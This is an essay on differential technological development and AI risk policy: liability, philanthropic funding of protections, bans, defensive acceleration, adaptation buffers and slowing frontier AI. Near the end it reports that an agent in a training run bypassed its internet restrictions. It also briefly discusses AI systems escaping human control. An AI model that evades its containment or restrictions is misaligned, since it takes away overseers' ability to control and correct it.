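Legal liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, but only up to what they own. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Insurance doesn't cover the rest if the worst case is too large for insurers. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of American nuclear operators partly because private insurers wouldn't cover a major accident.

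The people who make a protection can also face liability for it. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over side effects had made childhood vaccines an unattractive business in the United States, and in 1986 Congress shielded manufacturers from many of these claims. Amy Finkelstein studied that law together with two later policies that enlarged the market for vaccines. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely, but patents didn't rise. The policies seem to have brought existing knowledge into use rather than produced new science, which is still valuable when the delay is in rollout.

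The optimists' case is harder to make for hospitals and water utilities. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security companies have little reason to design products for such a small and fragmented group of customers. Even if cheap AI attacks raise demand for protection, training enough security staff could take years.

### When a philanthropist changes nothing

Donations do less to speed up protection when a working market would have supplied it anyway. Suppose a charity pays for a code scanner that comes out in January, and a company then cancels a similar one it had planned to release in July. Users get a scanner six months earlier than they otherwise would have. If the company had also planned to release its scanner in January, the donation would have achieved nothing.

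Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three versions of this problem. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, they may cut their own spending in response to the donation, or AI may become so good at the work that anybody could repeat it later for almost nothing. A tool can also become useless before it is finished if people stop using the kind of model it was built around.

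Paying to get a protection a few months earlier can still be worthwhile if the timing is right. A scanner that arrives six months early is much more valuable if attackers get a comparable tool three months after its release than if they get one five years after. The benefit of an early start may also grow over time, for example if the first users produce data that improves the next version.

Donors can look for work that companies wouldn't do anyway. The clinic's tool is a good candidate, since most of its benefit goes to people who aren't paying. Work that AI will automate slowly is another, such as biological experiments or anything that needs people's judgement. Forethought also suggests paying for demonstrations, because a company that sees a product succeed may then invest its own money, so the donation would increase private spending instead of replacing it.

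### Four ways to pay

Funders who decide to step in can pay for the attempt or for the result.

| Method | What the funder pays for | Who loses money if the attempt fails | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Work on an unfinished idea | The funder | Open-ended American defence awards produced more successful inventions than traditional contracts |
| Prize | The best performance on a test | The competitors | AI Cyber Challenge finalists found 77% of planted software flaws |
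| Procurement | A product the funder will use | Mostly the seller | The average price of a microchip fell from about $50 in 1962 to just over $2 in 1968 |
| Advance purchase commitment | A future product, if it meets an agreed standard | The developer | Pneumococcal vaccines reached more than 150 million children |

Grants suit early research, when nobody can yet describe the finished product. For the hospital programme, UPGRADE, the American government's agency for ambitious health research, ARPA-H, has brought together equipment makers, security experts and hospital staff. One team is building a simulated hospital for testing patches. No published results yet show whether the tools work in a real hospital. The defence comparison, which Acemoglu cites, suggests that funders do better when they let applicants propose the idea than when they specify it in detail.

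A prize costs the funder little if everyone fails, but competitors need money to take part, so DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each before the AI Cyber Challenge. A prize also rewards only what the contest measures, and this contest ended before anyone had to install a patch.

The American government bought almost all the early microchips, mainly for missiles and the Apollo space programme. Its orders let manufacturers gain experience while chips were still too expensive for most companies, although prices would probably have fallen eventually without those orders. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to support AI security tools in a similar way, by promising to buy tools that meet a set standard and use them on their own networks. Developers would then have a first customer, and cautious buyers such as hospitals would have some evidence that the tools work.

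An advance purchase commitment helps when the eventual users can't pay enough to cover development. Suppose a vaccine costs $200 million to develop and $2 a dose to make, and poor countries will buy 50 million doses at $3. The manufacturer would earn only $50 million before development costs, so it doesn't develop the vaccine. If donors promise to add $3 a dose, it would earn $200 million and break even. The donors spend their $150 million only if the vaccine works.

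In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Two manufacturers already had suitable vaccines in late-stage development, so the programme is better evidence about building factories and delivering doses than about inventing vaccines. With hospital software, delivery may need the money most. A funder could pay for each hospital still running a patching tool after a year, rather than for each copy sold.

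## Attempts to change the order on purpose

A charity that pays for hospital security software is trying to bring a protection forward. People can also try to hold a danger back. In 2002 Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, proposed doing both under the name "differential technological development". The argument for it has four steps:

1. If a technology is useful, somebody will probably build it.
2. Bans on dangerous technologies leak.
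3. The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do.
4. People can change that order.

The argument needs only weak versions of its first two steps, which are easy to accept. The fourth step is the most doubtful because it requires people to know which technologies to speed up.

### Whether somebody builds everything useful

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a strong version of the first step, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture would be false if a capability were possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or if people could develop a technology but never did.

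Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with an airscrew, and engineers built helicopters a few centuries later. In 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about using genetics to improve human health, and doctors now use gene therapy. Sandberg gives both examples, but they probably make the conjecture look stronger than it is, since people remember the old ideas that came true. The conjecture also has no deadline, so a technology not yet built can't count against it.

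For planning, it is enough that many developers decide separately. Suppose n developers each have a chance p of wrongly concluding that a harmful project is worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten developers and 96% with thirty. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it applies even if every developer means well. Developers can weaken it by sharing what they know before they decide.

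Even if the conjecture is true, people still have some choice. Bostrom points out that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### How badly bans leak

Sandberg surveys attempts to ban or restrict technologies and finds that none was watertight. Decades of drug enforcement have drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, while their production and use remain widespread. That is a bad pattern for anyone who wants protections to arrive before the dangers.

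Other bans have mostly held. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons meant to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg concludes that a ban is more likely to work if few people want the technology, if one authority can decide on the ban and enforce it, and if the technology either needs large, costly and visible equipment or is obvious when used. The table applies those conditions to four of Sandberg's cases and two from AI.

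| Technology | Hard to hide? | Little demand? | One point of control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes, once in use | Yes | No | Most governments support the ban |
| Human cloning | Partly | Yes | No | The bans have mostly held |
| Online gambling in the United States | Partly | No | Nearly, through banks and card companies | Payment rules held the market back until states began to legalise it |
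| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | Use is widespread |
| Training a frontier model | Yes | No | No | No ban yet |
| Running an open-weight model at home | No | No | No | No ban yet |

A ban can still delay a disaster even if some laboratories evade it. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the first year is 63%. If a ban closes all but five secret laboratories, the cumulative risk takes 20 years to reach 63%. The delay could be shorter, because the people who defy the ban may be the most reckless. If each of the five laboratories has a 4% chance a year, the risk reaches 63% in about five years.

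How strictly a ban must be enforced depends on the danger. Bostrom says imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is still too dismissive of bans, and compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also suggests that opponents of nuclear power may have stopped some kinds of reactor without outlawing them, by making them too expensive for anyone to explore.

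Enforcing limits on a technology can be difficult and dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Limiting the spread of AI could be harder, because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, while someone who wants to run a published AI model only has to download a file.

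### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

The third step, that order matters, is much harder to apply to technologies that don't exist yet than to vaccines and sea voyages. Bostrom's main example in 2002 was molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, including some that could copy themselves. He argued that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should come first. People would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and it could help them develop defences against nanotechnology sooner, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

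The argument depends on what else changes when the order changes. In this invented example, each technology has a 10% chance of ending civilisation if people get no help with it.

| What happens | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology comes first | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| Superintelligence comes first and helps defenders | 10% | 1% | 89% |
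| The same, but with less time to make it safe | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Superintelligence comes first but mainly helps attackers | 10% | 20% | 72% |

The second row illustrates Bostrom's argument. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, raises the problem in the third row, that hurrying superintelligence leaves less time to work out how to control it. In that row, the benefit disappears once hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above about 18%. Nielsen raises the problem in the last row, that superintelligence might help people build dangerous nanotechnology more than it helps them defend against it.

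McAleese points out that slowing nanotechnology would give the same order without rushing superintelligence. That seems clearly better if people can do it. Nielsen also observes that in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, while today the reverse is true. People's views about which technology is the protection may depend partly on which danger they are talking about.

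### What a year's delay does

State risks, such as the risk of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, build up for as long as people are exposed to them. Step risks, also called transition risks, come mostly at once, when a new technology arrives. Delaying superintelligence could reduce its step risk if researchers use the time well, but each year of delay adds another year of exposure to every state risk.

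McAleese made a rough comparison in 2022 that counted only existential risks, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. He guessed that superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by one percentage point. Most of the other figures come from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. The last row spreads the risk from new technologies evenly over the century, a simplification that McAleese doesn't make.

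| Effect of delaying superintelligence by a year | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One more year of safety research | −1 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | +0.0001 |
| Nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | +0.003 |
| Engineered pandemics and other new technologies | +0.08 |

On these numbers, delay reduces risk about 300 times as much as the state risks increase it. Including the risk from the new technologies lowers that ratio to about 12 to 1. But the first row is a guess, and if a year of research removed only a tenth of a point, delay would remove barely as much risk as it adds.

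*Differential technological development*, an essay that builds a simple model from survey answers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that faster AI could easily lower the total risk of the worst catastrophes. It also warns that other plausible inputs would reverse this result. Calculations like these can show which number matters most, in this case the rate at which safety research reduces risk. Until that rate is known, they can't show whether to delay.

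A delay can also change who builds the technology. If computer chips keep getting cheaper during the delay, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence afterward, and McAleese expects the smaller ones to have less money for safety.

### Knowing what to speed up

The order in which technologies arrive can't always be changed. In 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg saw that a flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight, so nobody could have built aeroplanes before such engines existed. Where the order can be changed, somebody has to decide which technology is the protective one.

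Nielsen argues that it is often unclear whether a technology reduces or increases risk, and not only for missile shields. A vaccine normally protects people, but a government could vaccinate its own soldiers and then spread the disease. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

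Forecasts have also failed badly. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Ufimtsev publish his work on radar because they saw no military use in it, but it later helped to produce a stealth bomber.

These are good reasons to avoid grand predictions, but many useful decisions don't need them. Sandberg thinks people can foresee a danger more easily when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones long before anyone built a bomb. It also helps when a technology improves gradually and spreads slowly, because people can watch early versions in use. A protection is easier to judge if it acts directly on the problem and people can measure the result, as with an air filter. A program meant to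 improve public debate would work through the choices of millions of people, so its effects are much harder to predict.

Supporters often say that speeding up a protection needs no consensus. Sandberg treats this as the good side of the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of recognising a good project, there is an 89% chance that at least one pays for it. But this only helps when funders can classify the project correctly. If each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful tool for a protective one, there is a 65% chance that at least one funds the harmful tool. Nielsen's advice to seek independent assessments, and to repeat them as a project develops, is therefore most useful for ambiguous cases.

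### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to build much more technology that protects against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. Cleaner indoor air and more secure software are typical examples. He prefers tools that work without a powerful central authority, because that authority could itself become a danger.

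Critics reply that defence has to work in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that it can, since some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to stop. They also expect powerful AI to reach terrorists eventually, and threats of retaliation don't deter people who are willing to die.

If defenders have an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each of five fields, their chance of succeeding in all five is only 59%. If they instead have a 99% chance in four fields and a 50% chance in the fifth, the overall chance is 48%, and perfecting the four strong defences would raise it only to 50%.

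That is a convincing objection to relying on defence alone, but a much less convincing one to building defences, because most attacks wouldn't end civilisation and are still worth stopping. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks. The calculation also suggests spending the next dollar on the weakest defence rather than the most promising one. That probably means biology, where controls on dangerous materials could provide some of the protection that vaccines can't provide in time.

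A stronger defence can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A thief who hears that a hotel will replace its locks in June has a reason to come in May, and a missile shield can push a rival to fire sooner. This problem is serious for defences that protect one country from another, but much smaller for masks or software patches that every country can use, since they don't give their owner a safer way to attack. Sharing a defence widely therefore makes it less provocative, and installing it quickly leaves less time for anyone to attack before it works.

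### Speeding up chosen AI applications

Forethought has a narrower plan, which is to pick AI applications that would reduce the largest risks and get them into use sooner. General progress in AI will make most of these applications possible eventually. People can act on four things that determine how long each takes to follow:

- Data: they can collect examples for training, such as records of mistakes that decision-makers made, or write tests that show developers whether an application is improving.
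- Tooling: they can build the software around a model that lets it use other programs and check its work. The next model may make that software obsolete, but it could still help during a critical few months.
- Computing power: they can persuade companies and governments to reserve some for protective research once AI does much of the work.
- Adoption: they can make a tool easier to use and get institutions ready for it before it exists.

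Some of the applications would make other agreements easier. For example, an AI inspector might check that a laboratory was obeying a treaty without revealing the laboratory's other secrets. Forethought warns that coordination tools could also help a small group seize power, so the classification problem applies to them too.

The most awkward objection is that work on protective AI may speed up AI in general. Nielsen has argued that some alignment research plausibly already has. Forethought replies in its appendices that a negotiation tool, for example, has little to do with core AI research. Such a tool might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from building more capable models, so Forethought expects the net effect to be small. This reply is weaker for automated research, where methods developed for safety could easily help with capability. Forethought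 accepts that any such speed-up is a drawback to weigh against the benefit.

Speeding up one protection can also speed up dangerous AI, which leaves less time to finish every other protection. Suppose a project brings one protection forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by one. Defenders gain five months on that protection, but if ten others are unfinished, they lose a month on each. The project may still be worthwhile if its protection matters most, but any assessment has to count the time lost on the others.

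### Differential access

Developers can give defenders a capability first without anyone having to invent a separate protective technology. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, sets out three approaches for AI tools used in computer security. Developers would promote access to the least risky tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even when denying access, they would look for ways to help defenders.

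Project Glasswing has since tried this on a large scale, with the benefits and delays already described. Its basic limit is that one company controls only its own model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such control blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones. The paper calls for more effort to reduce the harm a capability does once people have it.

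### Adaptation buffers

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that dual-use capabilities will spread and combines some early restriction with preparation. The preparation would happen during an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

Toner reasons that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while matching what last year's best model could do gets cheaper. Trying to keep a fixed capability away from terrorists is therefore like policing uranium if a bomb needed less of it each year. Inspectors could watch only enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil.

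If a capability costs C to reproduce at first, an attacker can afford to spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the attacker can reproduce it after

ln(C/B)/ln(k)

years. With C at $100 million, B at $1 million and k at 3, that is 4.2 years. If k is 10, it is two years. The buffer is often much shorter, because attackers don't have to train anything if somebody else publishes a comparable model. The 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks in 2026 is a better guide for software.

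People can use the buffer between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI ability and the publication of similar models to train the staff of water and power companies, stockpile masks, or build new AI abilities into security products. They can also lengthen the buffer by starting before the demonstration or delaying publication. Suppose a protection takes 18 months to build and install, and the buffer is 12 months. Attackers would then have a six-month advantage. A reliable forecast that lets people start four months before the demonstration, combined with a two-month delay in publishing similar models, would remove that advantage.

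Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear sign that models had made beginners competent virologists, so the warning may have come early. An early warning makes this strategy work, provided people keep preparing when the danger takes longer than expected.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy has limits. If AI advances very fast, several buffers could run out at about the same time, and Toner is not optimistic about society's chances in that case. The strategy deals with people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of recovering from that.

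### Slowing the frontier

Forethought puts more effort into speeding up protections than into delaying dangers, partly because delaying them provokes opposition and partly because a rival may do what one developer declines to do. In 2026, however, some people building frontier models began asking for development to slow down.

In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned shortly before, warning that AI could kill everyone. In October current and former employees of AI companies described the risks to New York's city council.

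Others opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the end of September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

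Outside evaluators may catch problems, but they don't slow AI development by themselves. A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in February, when it weakened an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise no longer applied if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The effect of a pause depends on why the followers are behind. In this example, a leading company would normally demonstrate a dangerous capability in month 0, and anyone could run a similar model in month 6.

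| What the leading company does | Demonstrated | Widely available | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Pauses for four months, and followers who copy it slow down too | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| Pauses for four months, and followers don't need to copy it | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |

In the second row, everyone has four more months to prepare. In the last row, attackers get the capability on the same day as before, but defenders get four months less warning. If the worry is misuse, the leader might do better to develop the model, show defenders what it can do, and hold back the release.

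That wouldn't help if the model itself is the danger, because it could do harm before anyone releases it. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after reporting that an agent in a training run had bypassed its internet restrictions. Only pausing training or tightening containment addresses that problem.

The best argument for a slowdown that includes everyone is that people don't install protections faster when AI improves faster. If a hospital needs eight months to install a protection, the length of tasks that models can handle grows fourfold in that time if it doubles every four months, but only twofold if it doubles every eight. A general slowdown also delays AI-based defences, so it helps most where the defence already exists and people haven't finished installing it.

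Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development worldwide. They favour eventually using it for a long halt. Buterin, who supports defensive technology, has also suggested giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time, so it is possible to support both defensive technology and delay.

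An off switch would rely on the one condition in Sandberg's list that frontier training meets. Training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the most advanced machines that print them. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen guesses that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. Frontier training does not meet the other two conditions, because demand for AI is enormous and no single government controls its development.

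An agreement would also have to limit something that inspectors can measure. Barnett and Scher argue that governments can't yet ban only unsafe AI, because nobody can reliably tell from the outside whether a powerful model has dangerous goals. Inspectors could count chips instead. But reaching the same capability takes fewer chips each year, so an inspection system that could enforce a halt now might miss much of the relevant work in ten years.
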